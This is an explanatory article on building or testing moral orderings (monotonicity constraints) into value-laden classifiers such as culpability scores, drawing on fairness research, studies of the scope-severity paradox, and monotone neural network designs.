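# Building moral orderings into classifiers or testing for them afterwards: monotonicity constraints on models that make value judgements

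## What does it mean to build a moral ordering into a classifier?

A classifier is a model that learns from past cases how to give new cases a label or a score. Some classifiers are value-laden, meaning that their output expresses or informs a moral or legal judgement, such as how much blame a person bears, who merits a university place, which patient's need is greatest or whether a message is harmful. People often think such outputs should follow an ordering. For example, more harm should never lower a culpability score, and getting sicker should not move a patient down a transplant list. A monotonicity constraint turns such a view into a mathematical condition on the model. Engineers can impose the condition when they build the model or test for it afterwards.

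In an invented example, a model gives people a culpability score between 0 and 1 from three inputs. Harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (grave). Intent has four levels: accident, negligence, recklessness and purpose. Duress is yes or no, depending on whether someone forced the person to act. The intent scale is close to that of the Model Penal Code, a template statute for American states. *Corrective Justice as A Principle of Criminal Law* lists the Code's four main kinds of culpability as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The example drops knowledge and adds accident at the bottom. Harm and intent also affect everyday blame. *Assigning Punishment*, a study of how readers respond to crime news, reports that people blame a drunk driver more for injuring a person than for damaging a tree, all else being equal, and blame intended harm more than the same harm done unintentionally.

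So the example has three orderings. More harm should never lower the score, more intent should never lower it, and duress should never raise it. Suppose that training produced these scores for people who acted without duress:

| Intent | Harm 0 | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Recklessness | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
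| Purpose | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The row for recklessness contains a violation, a pair of cases that the model ranks in the opposite order from the moral ordering. A reckless person who did harm of degree 2 scores 0.66, while one who did harm of degree 3 scores 0.58. The rest of the table follows the ordering, and the model might well be accurate on average. But the person who scored 0.66 has a fair complaint, since doing more harm would have brought a lower score.

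### The definition

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, split the inputs into z, the one input with a moral direction, and x, all the rest. A model f is monotone in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

In the table, z is harm and x is the combination of recklessness and no duress. The condition fails when z = 2 and d = 1. For duress, the inequality is reversed. If f is smooth, the condition means that the slope of f in z is never negative.

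This condition is demanding because it must hold for every pair, so one violation breaks it, even among inputs that rarely occur. It is also weak in one respect, because ≥ permits ties and a model that gives everybody 0.5 therefore satisfies all three orderings. Wang and Gupta also define a strict version, with > in place of ≥, which rules out ties. The property carries over from scores to labels. If the court treats everyone who scores above 0.6 as culpable, a monotone score guarantees that extra harm never moves a person out of that class.

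The same x appears on both sides of the inequality to express the condition that all else is equal. "All else" covers only the model's other inputs, not every other fact about the case. If the model has no input for provocation, two people can have identical inputs even though one was provoked and the other wasn't, a difference any juror would see.

The ordering leaves many pairs of cases unranked. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, use the idea of dominance, where one case dominates another if it is at least as high on every constrained input. Purposeful harm of degree 3 dominates reckless harm of degree 2. The definition above changes only one input at a time, but applying it repeatedly shows that a monotone model must score the dominating case at least as high. Negligent harm of degree 3 and purposeful harm of degree 1 are incomparable because each is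 higher on one input, so a monotone model may rank them either way. With duress included, the example has 32 possible cases and 496 pairs. The three orderings rank 268 of those pairs and leave 228 to be learned from the data.

Real models usually also have inputs on which nobody wants to impose a direction, such as the type of offence. Monotonicity is then partial, meaning that some inputs are constrained and the others are free. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, put test scores in the constrained group and years in one's current job in the free group. For a set of German loan records with 58 attributes, they constrained only seven, including savings, length of employment and (in the inverse direction) the size of the loan. They chose the seven and their directions intuitively, reasoning that nobody should lose by having more money in reserve. This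 choice is a moral judgement, and no later step in the mathematics checks it. A free input may still change how much a constrained one matters. For example, harm could weigh heavily in assault cases and lightly in fraud cases, as long as more harm never counts in a person's favour.

### Ranking one kind of wrong above another

Everything so far concerns individual monotonicity, which constrains one input at a time. It cannot express the view that a felony is more serious than a misdemeanour, because a model could raise its score for each past felony and each past misdemeanour and still raise it more for a misdemeanour.

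Pairwise monotonicity closes this gap, and Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish two strengths of it. Let u be the number of past felonies, v the number of past misdemeanours and x the remaining inputs. Strong pairwise monotonicity is the condition

f(u + c, v, x) ≥ f(u, v + c, x) for every u, v and x and every c > 0.

Weak pairwise monotonicity is the same inequality, but only for cases where u = v. If a person has one felony and no misdemeanours, the strong condition requires a further felony to add at least as much as a further misdemeanour would. The weak condition does not apply, because the two counts already differ. On records of Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, Chen and Ye's weakly constrained model gave two felonies a lower value (0.37) than one felony and one misdemeanour (0.50).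 Under the strong constraint, the values were 0.54 and 0.53.

Chen and Ye illustrate the case for the weak form with late payments, some recent and some more than two years old. A recent one should count for more, other things being equal, but a tenth recent late payment may reveal less than a first old one, so the comparison is fair only when the two counts start equal. Strong monotonicity implies weak. For yes-or-no inputs the two are equivalent, because an input can rise only from "no", so both inputs start at the same value.

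Both forms of pairwise monotonicity need a common unit. Felonies and misdemeanours have one, since both are counts of convictions, but steps of harm and steps of intent do not. Pairwise monotonicity therefore cannot determine whether negligent harm of degree 3 is worse than purposeful harm of degree 1 unless someone first decides how many steps of harm a step of intent is worth, which is the original moral question.

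### Orderings thought right and orderings thought true

The same inequality can rest on a belief about how the world works or on a belief about what is right. The first kind is predictive monotonicity, which good enough data could overturn. Cano and colleagues give the example that a company's higher debt ratio should never mean a lower risk of bankruptcy. The second kind is normative monotonicity, which people require whether or not the data show it. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, treats the requirement on financial risk scores as "a normative commitment rather than an empirical hypothesis". A model that breaks the ordering is then inadmissible however well it predicts, and only a moral argument could remove the requirement.

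A single constraint often rests on both a predictive belief and a moral one. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, argue that old lapses should count for less than recent ones because older information is less predictive. They add that modellers should enforce the rule "for fairness' sake" even if the data suggest the opposite, because forgiveness is part of moral life and people need the chance to improve. Their case for ranking felonies above misdemeanours also has a predictive part and a moral part, but the moral part itself relies on a prediction about incentives. They argue that if a misdemeanour brought the heavier punishment, an offender might turn the next one into a felony. Evidence could count against that prediction, which would not be a problem for an argument that felonies deserve heavier punishment.

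The distinction matters most when the two kinds of ordering point in opposite directions, and the standard example is youth. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018), Stevenson and Slobogin point out that being young raises the predicted risk of crime but lowers blameworthiness. They estimate that age alone can explain almost 60% of the variation in the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who reads "high risk" as a judgement of character will therefore hold a defendant's youth against them, although, as Stevenson and Slobogin put it, youth "cannot be a culpability-aggravator". A risk model whose score falls with age and a culpability model whose score rises from adolescence into adulthood can both be sound. A single score used for both purposes can satisfy the two orderings only by ignoring age over that range, so a designer has to decide what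 the score measures before imposing any constraint.

### Where the proposal comes from

Statisticians have long used monotonicity to stabilize estimates when data are scarce or noisy. The proposal to use it for moral ends is recent and appeared in two places at about the same time.

Cole and Williamson define fairness in terms of two kinds of resentment. A person has grounds for class resentment if the same qualifications would have earned a better score with a different protected attribute, such as race or gender. They have grounds for score resentment if *worse* qualifications would have earned a better score, as when an employer's model rejects a candidate for being overqualified. Existing definitions of individual fairness, under which similar people should get similar outcomes, guard against class resentment but not score resentment. Cole and Williamson call a model monotonically fair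 if no possible person could have either complaint. To build such a model, they leave out the protected attribute and make the score non-decreasing in every qualification.

Wang and Gupta, both at Google Research, began from two social norms: do not penalise good attributes, and "favor the less fortunate". For example, a fine should not shrink as the speeding gets worse, a juvenile should not get a heavier penalty than an adult for the same crime, and an emergency room should not move patients back in the queue for having waited longer.

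The two proposals agree on good attributes but conflict on the less fortunate. Wang and Gupta keep poverty as an input and let it move the score in one direction only. If wealth counts as a protected attribute, a richer student who scores below an otherwise identical poorer one then has the complaint that Cole and Williamson call class resentment. Only a score that ignores wealth avoids this complaint from both richer and poorer students, and such a score does nothing for the poor. Monotonicity therefore does not supply a theory of fairness, and the moral content comes from the choice of inputs and directions.

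Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological because it lays down a rule for how the model may respond to each individual, whatever totals result. They connect it with the prima facie duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, which bind unless a weightier duty competes, and the condition that all else is equal does similar work here. Harm must count against a person, yet duress or lack of intent can outweigh it. Most research on fair machine learning compares averages across groups instead, and Wang and Gupta class that work as consequentialist. They illustrate the contrast with a national agency that funds schools. Put numbers on it: in one state the agency funds 70% of poor schools and 40% of rich ones, in another 30% of poor schools and 50% of rich ones. If each state has equally many schools of both kinds, the national rates are 50% for poor schools and 45% for rich ones, and a test that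 asks only whether poor schools do at least as well on average is satisfied. Poor schools in the second state still lose out to rich ones. A model that takes the state as its only other input, and is monotone in poverty, cannot produce that result. (Nor does it guarantee good averages, which is a separate problem.)

"Deontological" describes the form of the constraint better than it describes the reasons people give for it. Chen and Zhang's argument about incentives is an argument from consequences, and someone could just as well demand equal group rates as a matter of right.

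### Construction, penalty and audit

A classifier has a moral ordering built in when its form rules out violations of that ordering for every possible input, whatever the model learns. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this guarantee hard monotonicity. In the simplest version, the score is a sum of separate curves, one per input feature, and the training procedure prevents the curve for harm from ever falling. Unlike a fairness measure based on averages, the guarantee does not depend on which people are in the data.

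Soft monotonicity adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, without changing the model's form. The penalty grows when the model violates the ordering at the points checked. Those points usually come from the data set, so the ordering may fail on inputs unlike the training data, as Sartor and colleagues observe. Tan objects that the violations remaining after a penalty is applied vary with the input and are difficult to audit. Certification can add a mathematical proof that the trained model follows the ordering everywhere in a stated range of inputs, but Sartor and colleagues warn that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Chen and Ye increased their penalties until no violations remained at a grid of points, and acknowledged that certification was not yet available for their three kinds of monotonicity.

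An audit checks a finished model for violations in chosen or sampled pairs. Cole and Williamson measured the share of people in a test set who scored below a comparable peer with worse qualifications. In the German loan records, a peer had to match on 51 attributes, so few people had one, and the measured share understates the problem. Language models that assign blame can also be audited. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models assign fault in everyday disputes of the kind people post online to ask whether they were in the wrong, then altered the stories and checked whether the verdicts changed. In one alteration, the narrator added that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted. These alterations test consistency, whereas a test of an ordering would make the injury in the story more serious and check that the blame did not decrease.

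In the culpability example, an audit can establish as much as a proof. Changing one input by one level at a time gives 64 comparisons between neighbouring cases, and if all 64 come out right, so does every longer chain of these steps. When an input varies continuously, or is a written description of what happened, a tester cannot check every comparison.

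## Why do trained classifiers break such orderings?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels in the data as closely as possible. This process doesn't include a moral ordering, so the model will follow one only if the data lead it to. Often the data contain too few relevant cases or omit a fact that matters. In other cases, the people who labeled the data did not follow the ordering themselves. The cause matters because more data can make up for a shortage of cases but cannot correct a bias in the labels.

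### Too few cases

Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from the student's undergraduate grade average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A school that used the predictions to award places or scholarships would favor a GPA of 2.7 over 3.5 among applicants with an LSAT score of 15, and an LSAT score of 10 over 15 among applicants with a GPA of 2.5. A model made of many small decision trees also sometimes favored lower values of each input, and an additive model, which sums one curve per input, did so for GPA.

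Even with 19,064 students in the training set and only two inputs, some combinations of GPA and LSAT score are rare. For those combinations, the network may have fitted chance patterns in the results of a handful of students.

A large data set can contain very few examples in the range where an ordering matters. Wang and Gupta's credit example uses records of 30,000 Taiwanese card holders to predict default from marital status and the number of months a payment is overdue. The model gave people five or six months overdue a lower risk of default than people two or three months overdue. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months overdue, and the model reproduced their average default rates. In a group of 20 people with the same delay, chance alone can easily move the default rate by ten percentage points.

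### Small effects and thin tails

Many moral orderings concern counts of bad things, such as past offences or missed payments. Chen and Zhang argue that such counts make violations more likely. Most people have a count of zero or one, so the data have a thin tail, with few cases at high counts. Each further unit also tends to add less than the one before, which economists call a diminishing marginal effect. As the count rises, the model therefore has to detect a smaller difference from fewer cases.

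To measure the problem, they simulated an outcome that truly rises with every unit:

y = log(c + x) + noise

Here x is a count that follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the noise has standard deviation σ, and a larger c makes the curve flatter. Each simulated data set had 10,000 cases. Chen and Zhang averaged y at each count from 0 to 4 and checked whether the averages ever fell as the count rose. They varied one quantity at a time, keeping the others at c = 10, σ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

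| Quantity varied | Values | Share of data sets with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness (c) | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 1.8%, 10.4%, 15.8%, 21.6% |
| Noise (σ) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7%, 8.3%, 20.1%, 24.9% |
| Mean count (λ) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 29.8%, 20.1%, 7.9%, 3.4% |

The setting common to all three rows gives between 7.9% and 10.4% because high counts are rare. Of the 10,000 cases, about 6,000 have a count of 0, about 126 have a count of 3 and only about 16 have a count of 4. The true rise from 3 to 4 is log(14/13), or 0.074, but the average of 16 cases is typically off by 0.05, so noise reverses the last step in roughly one data set in twelve.

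Pairwise orderings were violated much more often. Chen and Zhang added a second, rarer count with a weaker effect, making the outcome 1.2 log(10 + x₁) + log(10 + x₂) + noise. Here x₁ could represent felonies and x₂ misdemeanours. The averages violated individual monotonicity for x₁ in 5.4% of data sets and for x₂ in 21.6%, but violated the pairwise ordering of x₁ over x₂ in 69.2%.

This is because a pairwise ordering compares two steps that may be nearly equal. A fourth felony adds 0.089 and a fourth misdemeanour adds 0.074, a gap of only 0.015. The estimate of that gap also combines the errors of four averages, two of which rest on about 16 and 7 cases. By the same arithmetic, four times as much data would cut the failure rate for a single count from about 8% to well under 1%, but the pairwise ordering would need more than a million cases to get below 5%.

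Chen and Zhang's simulation counts violations in averages of the data, not in trained models. But a flexible model that follows those averages will reproduce the violations, and their real examples suggest that this happens. Among 7,214 Florida defendants, the rate of reoffending drops sharply between two and three juvenile misdemeanours, and at two charges it is higher for misdemeanours than for felonies. An unconstrained additive network that Chen and Zhang trained on those records gave misdemeanours much more weight than felonies. Another, trained on data from 470 lung cancer patients, 70 of whom died within a year of surgery, treated a cough as a worse sign than coughing up blood.

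### A fact missing from the inputs

An ordering can also fail even when the data are plentiful and accurate. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. If its graduates are strong, people with a 2.7 may pass the bar more often than people with a 3.5 from elsewhere, and a model that doesn't include the university as an input will rank a 2.7 above a 3.5. More data of the same kind would only make that ranking more certain. Adding the university as an input could fix the problem, because the model could then compare students from the same university.

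Sometimes an extra input creates the violation. Chen and Zhang's law school model used both first-year and cumulative averages as inputs, and a better first-year average lowered the predicted chance of passing the bar. They call the pattern misleading and note that the effect was too small to matter for accuracy. But the prediction may have been sound, because if two students have the same cumulative average, the one with the better first year probably did worse afterwards. Chen and Zhang's moral objection holds either way, since a school that used this model would discourage its first-year students from working hard.

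### Labels that carry a bias

In a toy example from Wang and Gupta, a model predicts a résumé's score from the candidate's years of experience. The predicted score drops as experience increases in two parts of the range. The drop among people with little experience comes from overfitting, and more data would smooth it away. The drop among people with long experience comes from age discrimination in the training scores, so it would persist with more scores from the same source.

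Wang and Gupta's data may be a real case of this. The data come from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to fund classroom projects. The label marks a project as "exciting", which depends partly on whether donors funded it in full. With only the school's poverty level and the number of pupils as inputs, an unconstrained model favoured neither poorer schools nor projects that reached more pupils. The data set has 619,327 proposals, so a shortage of cases is an unlikely explanation, and the model may have learned what donors like.

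### Do people punish more when there are more victims?

A culpability model would probably learn from the verdicts of judges, jurors or paid annotators, so whether it follows an ordering will depend partly on whether those verdicts do. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from three studies reported in 2010 by the psychologist Loran Nordgren and the legal scholar Mary-Hunter McDonnell. In these studies, harming more people brought *less* punishment, a pattern they named the scope-severity paradox.

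In Nordgren and McDonnell's first study, 60 participants read about a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients (Cognition and Culture, *The scope-severity paradox*). Those who read about 3 victims thought the crime was more serious than those who read about 30. According to Kellogg School of Management's *The 'scope-severity paradox'* (2010), the first group also recommended a longer sentence and could list about three more traits when describing one of the victims. Nordgren and McDonnell concluded that people respond to victims they can picture, and that a crowd is hard to picture.

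The second study tested this explanation using the case of a company that sold tainted food. Participants who saw a photograph of one victim with her name and occupation recommended a harsher punishment than those who got only a basic description. Cognition and Culture reports that identifying victims removed the reversal but did not produce the expected moral ordering. Participants recommended the same punishment whatever the number of victims.

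For the third study, Nordgren and McDonnell collected 133 American jury verdicts from 2000 to 2009 (Cognition and Culture gives 136) against defendants who had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide* reports that punitive damages, the part of an award meant as punishment, fell as the number of victims rose. Total damages per plaintiff also tended to fall. But the cases differ in more than the number of victims. TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties* quotes the columnist Ben Goldacre, who suggested that mass cases may involve larger companies, with better lawyers and more deniable lines of responsibility. We therefore can't conclude from these verdicts that the number of victims caused the lower awards, but a model trained on them could still learn the pattern.

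Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, found a similar reversal for a milder wrong. They asked 127 people about a dentist who goes on a fishing trip and postpones the appointments of one, three or ten patients in pain. Participants named the smallest fair compensation for each patient and rated their support for suspending the dentist's licence and for a lawsuit. Multiplying the compensation by the number of patients gives the totals here:

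| Patients | Compensation for each | Total compensation | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,562 | $2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | $981 | $2,943 | 3.23 |
| 10 | $1,444 | $14,444 | 4.15 |

Support for sanctions was significantly lower with several victims than with one, but did not differ significantly between three victims and ten. Total compensation, however, rose with the number of victims. A model trained on the sanctions ratings would learn to violate the ordering, but a model trained on total compensation would not.

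The results also count against a rival explanation of the paradox. A commenter on Cognition and Culture's article proposed that people grasp numbers up to three exactly and larger ones only roughly. If so, a reversal should appear between 3 and 30 but not between 1 and 3, yet in the dentist study the fall came between 1 and 3.

Konis and colleagues acknowledge that the dentist could easily have treated a single patient and still gone fishing, so harming just one may have seemed less excusable regardless of how people weighed the number of victims. Their next experiment made the harm equally avoidable whether there was one client or five. A financial adviser leaves work early without selling his clients' shares, and the next day each client loses $2,500. The 91 participants rated how hurt a client was, how badly the adviser had broken the client's trust and how guilty he should feel. The combined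 rating averaged 6.34 out of 10 for one client and 5.63 for five. Ratings did not differ significantly between five clients who had a joint plan and five who did not know of one another.

This measure mixes the adviser's guilt with the suffering of each client, and a person might reasonably think that shared losses hurt less. In a third experiment, which used the victims as judges, Konis and colleagues gave 81 students false feedback on a test and then admitted the deception. Students who believed that everyone had received false feedback rated the deception 2.30 for immorality on a scale from 0 to 5, while those who believed that the researchers had picked them out because of their personality scores rated it 2.87. But picking someone out on those grounds might be a further wrong, so the number of victims was not the only difference.

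### Evidence that people do follow the ordering

Later experiments give the paradox less support. In *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?* (Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi, 2020), 779 French respondents judged one person's part in a fraud committed by 1, 2 or 30 people. Respondents were not clearly more lenient when there were more wrongdoers, but nearly half chose the highest severity rating, which left little room for a difference to appear. The study also did not test the effect of changing the number of victims.

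Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, studied that question more directly. They ran seven preregistered experiments with 6,075 American adults. In one, 585 people set prison sentences for pairs of crimes that differed only in number. Half of them judged the lesser crime of each pair first, and half judged the graver one first. The average sentences, in years, were:

| Crimes | Lesser, judged first | Lesser, judged second | Graver, judged first | Graver, judged second |
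|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault of two or three children | 30.39 | 38.40 | 40.87 | 38.24 |
| Armed robbery of one or several shops | 9.84 | 10.60 | 11.94 | 14.42 |
| Knife attack on one or two people | 22.35 | 24.56 | 27.74 | 29.55 |

The two "judged first" columns come from different people, as in Nordgren and McDonnell's experiments, but here the more serious crime received the longer sentence in all three pairs. The results don't refute the paradox, because the numbers of victims were smaller and closer together than 3 and 30, but they do show that it doesn't always hold.

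Geiser and colleagues did find that people were reluctant to lower a sentence. People who began with the lesser crime added 6.52 years on average for the graver one. Those who began with the graver crime took off only 2.33 years on average for the lesser one, and they gave both crimes the same sentence 62.9% of the time, compared with 23.4% for those who began with the lesser crime. Geiser and colleagues think people avoid calling one bad act less bad than another because they could seem to be making light of the lesser act.

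The reluctance persisted when 593 people saw both crimes side by side. Participants called for equal punishment 34.8% of the time when asked which crime deserved *more* punishment, and 59.9% of the time when asked which deserved *less*. But they reversed the ordering only about 1.5% of the time under either wording. Equal ratings were even more common when the question was about moral wrongness, at 77.1% and 85.3%.

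The evidence is more consistent when the harm gets worse but the number of victims stays the same. *Which Matters More*, a 2025 paper on blame and praise, reviews earlier work and concludes that observers generally judge more harshly when the victim's injury is more severe. Nobes et al. (2023) changed only the outcome of a story and found significantly more blame and punishment when the outcome was worse. In *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019), 200 participants could take money from a player who had proposed an unfair split of a dollar, and they took more as the split became more unfair.

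Studies of damages show the same pattern. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases, and the degree of harm to the plaintiff had a pronounced effect on the awards. *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (USDA Economic Research Service) found that injury severity was a major factor in real verdicts across 175 food poisoning lawsuits. Those awards include compensation, though, so they are only indirect evidence about blame.

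*To blame is human*, a systematic review, finds that even for large disasters, most studies show a small positive relationship between severity and blame. The pattern may not extend to every kind of wrong. Rottman and Young (2019) point out that people can pay surprisingly little attention to outcomes when they judge violations of purity, and sometimes condemn acts that someone only imagined.

Human judgements give good support to an ordering by severity of injury but mixed support to one by number of victims. A designer who combines the two in a single "harm" input would hide that difference.

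### What a model learns from such verdicts

Monotonicity permits ties, but ties in the training data can lead a model to violate it. If most annotators give two crimes the same sentence, the true curve between them is almost flat, and it was in such flat regions that noise caused violations in Chen and Zhang's simulation. If the average sentences are exactly equal, a model fitted to the data has about an even chance of ranking the pair the wrong way.

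How a project collects its labels can also produce a reversal. In Geiser and colleagues' results, people who had just judged an assault on three children gave the assault on two an average of 38.40 years, while people who had just judged the assault on two gave the assault on three an average of 38.24 years. If a data set took its labels for each crime from those groups, the lesser crime would get the longer average sentence, even though most individual annotators ranked the two correctly or tied them. The gap is about two months and could be chance, but a model trained on those labels alone would have no basis for ignoring it.

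When people really do punish less for more harm, training will reproduce the pattern. With enough data, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error approaches the average verdict for each combination of inputs. If juries award less on average when there are 30 victims than when there are 3, the model's score will also be lower for 30 victims. More verdicts from similar juries would only make its estimate of the difference more precise. Testing on further verdicts would not expose the fault either, because those verdicts contain the same pattern, so the violation makes the predictions more accurate.

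In the culpability example, the score for reckless people drops between harm 2 and harm 3, and we can't tell why from the scores alone. Suppose the labels were yes-or-no verdicts and the training data had only nine reckless people at harm 3. The share found guilty would then have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 9,000 such people, the standard error would be about half a point. The drop would almost certainly reflect the verdicts themselves, or some fact about the cases that influenced the jury but wasn't an input to the model, such as how vividly the victims came across in court.

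Better labels can remove some of these violations before anyone constrains the model. Kahneman and colleagues found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. Ratings of how severe the punishment should be are therefore likely to be less noisy labels than dollar amounts. It may also help to show annotators both cases and ask which deserves more punishment, since Geiser and colleagues found that this wording produced far fewer ties than asking which deserves less. Neither change will help if annotators still think, after comparing the cases, that the more harmful act deserves the lighter punishment.

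## How can a classifier be constructed so that it cannot break the ordering?

Engineers can guarantee the ordering by choosing a type of model that cannot represent its reversal. This is useful when annotators themselves punish more serious harm less, because more of their data will not teach a model the ordering. Nearly all such models rely on two facts about rising functions, which never fall when an input goes up. A weighted sum of rising functions is rising as long as no weight is negative, and a rising function of a rising function is also rising. The designs differ in how many rising functions they can represent, and one that excludes some of them imposes views about blame that nobody chose.

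### Weights that are never negative

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed curve called an activation. The oldest monotone design, from Archer and Wang in 1993, combines weights that are never negative with an activation that never falls. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) reports that Archer and Wang kept the weights from going negative by reducing the influence of training cases that would have pushed the network to break the ordering. Engineers now usually let training adjust an unrestricted number and use its square, absolute value or exponential as the weight.

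*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses squares and proves monotonicity one layer at a time. The proof starts with two cases, one of which is at least as high as the other on every input.

1. No weight is negative, so every weighted sum in the first layer is at least as high for the first case.
2. The activation never falls, so every unit's output is also at least as high for the first case.
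3. These outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn, up to the final score.

The proof does not use the training data, so it covers every possible input, including harms more serious than any in the records. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses the same design to check the safety of physical systems.

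For the culpability example, a very small network could have two units with the popular ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

a = ReLU(harm + intent − 2 × duress)

b = ReLU(2 × harm + intent − 2 × duress − 4)

score = 0.05 + 0.08a + 0.08b

Intent ranges from 0 (accident) to 3 (purpose), and duress is 0 or 1. For a reckless person who caused harm of degree 2 without duress, a is 4, b is 2 and the score is 0.53. If the harm is of degree 3, a is 5, b is 4 and the score rises to 0.77. The earlier model's drop from 0.66 to 0.58 cannot occur here, whatever weights training produces. Duress lowers the score for harm of degree 2 from 0.53 to 0.21.

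Duress has a negative weight because it should never raise the score. This does not break the rule, since the network could equally take "minus duress" as its input and give it a weight of 2. Only the first layer can contain such negative weights, because one in a later layer would reverse the effects of harm and intent as well.

Inputs without a required direction, such as the type of offence, can have first-layer weights of either sign. According to *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018), Lang proved in 2005 that restricting the first-layer weights of the constrained inputs is enough, provided that all later weights are positive. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) records each input's direction in a list, with 1 for an input that should raise the score, −1 for one that should lower it and 0 for a free one. For example, fraud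 could be a free input that is 1 in fraud cases and 0 in assault cases. A unit that computes ReLU(harm − 3 × fraud) would then count harm in full for assault and ignore it for fraud.

### What ReLU units rule out

In the small network, the scores for reckless people at harm 0 to 3 are 0.21, 0.29, 0.53 and 0.77, rising in steps of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.24. The steps can grow or stay the same but never shrink, a property called convexity. ReLU is convex, and Sartor and colleagues point out that combining rising convex functions always produces another rising convex function, so adding units and layers does not allow the steps to shrink.

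The original table's scores for purposeful harm were 0.45, 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93, so the steps between them shrink from 0.19 to 0.17 to 0.12. No ReLU network with non-negative weights can match these scores, and its best fit is a straight line. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same failure with the curve x³ between −1 and 1, which rises throughout but flattens as it approaches 0 from the left. Their constrained network fitted that half of the curve badly, and increasing its size from 2 units to 32 did not significantly improve the fit.

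This limit affects exactly the inputs that many moral orderings concern. Chen and Zhang expect each further past offence to add less than the one before, but in a constrained ReLU network the tenth must add at least as much as the first. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid lets the score level off as it approaches 1, but the score still can't rise to 0.6 and stay there.

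These networks are also limited in how they can combine inputs. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that they cannot even approximate the larger of two numbers, although that function is both rising and convex. Raising one constrained input can only switch more ReLU units on, so it can never make another constrained input matter less. Suppose a legal code said that blame follows harm or intent, whichever is greater. Once intent exceeded harm, a little more harm would make no difference. The network cannot represent this rule, even though the rule never lets more harm lower the score.

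### Networks that can level off

The older remedy is to use the sigmoid inside the network as well. To see why it works, write the scores for purposeful harm as a starting value plus a series of steps:

score = 0.45 + 0.19 × [harm ≥ 1] + 0.17 × [harm ≥ 2] + 0.12 × [harm ≥ 3]

Each bracket equals 1 when its statement is true and 0 otherwise. A steep sigmoid is close to such a step, and every step has a positive weight because the scores rise. The row for recklessness would need a weight of −0.08 for its last step, but the network cannot have negative weights. With enough steps, the same method can approximate any continuous rising curve as closely as needed.

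Daniels and Velikova extended the argument to several inputs in 2010, in a proof that Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce. For k inputs, a network with positive weights, sigmoid units and at most k hidden layers can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed and bounded range. Designs that can do this are called universal approximators. Daniels and Velikova also gave a simple monotone function of two inputs that such a network cannot fit with only one hidden layer.

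Sigmoid networks are hard to train, however. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at both ends, so if poor starting weights place a unit there, changing its weights has almost no effect on the output and training becomes very slow. The network's output also has an upper limit, so it cannot follow a trend beyond the data, but this is a minor problem for a score that has to stay between 0 and 1 anyway.

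Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU but mix it with two other activations in the same layer. One is its reflection, min(0, z), which rises and then goes flat. The other is a bounded, S-shaped curve assembled from the first two. A single reflected unit can already produce a plateau:

score = 0.66 + 0.18 × min(0, harm − 2)

This gives 0.30, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.66 at harm 0 to 3, which is almost the same as the original row for recklessness but without the drop. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that the mixed network is a universal approximator with at most as many layers as inputs. The proof relies entirely on the bounded units, but in their experiments networks made mostly of unbounded units trained more easily and did better.

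Sartor and colleagues showed that the bounded units are unnecessary if successive layers level off on opposite sides. ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right, and one applied to the other makes a step:

ReLU(min(0, αz − 0.5) + 1)

This function is 0 when z is below −0.5/α and 1 when z is above 0.5/α, so a larger α makes the step steeper. Three hidden layers of this kind can fit any finite set of cases whose scores respect the ordering, however many inputs there are. In the proof, the first layer draws a boundary between every two cases with different places in the ranking. The next two layers combine these boundaries into regions such as "at least as culpable as case i", and the output adds a non-negative step for each region.

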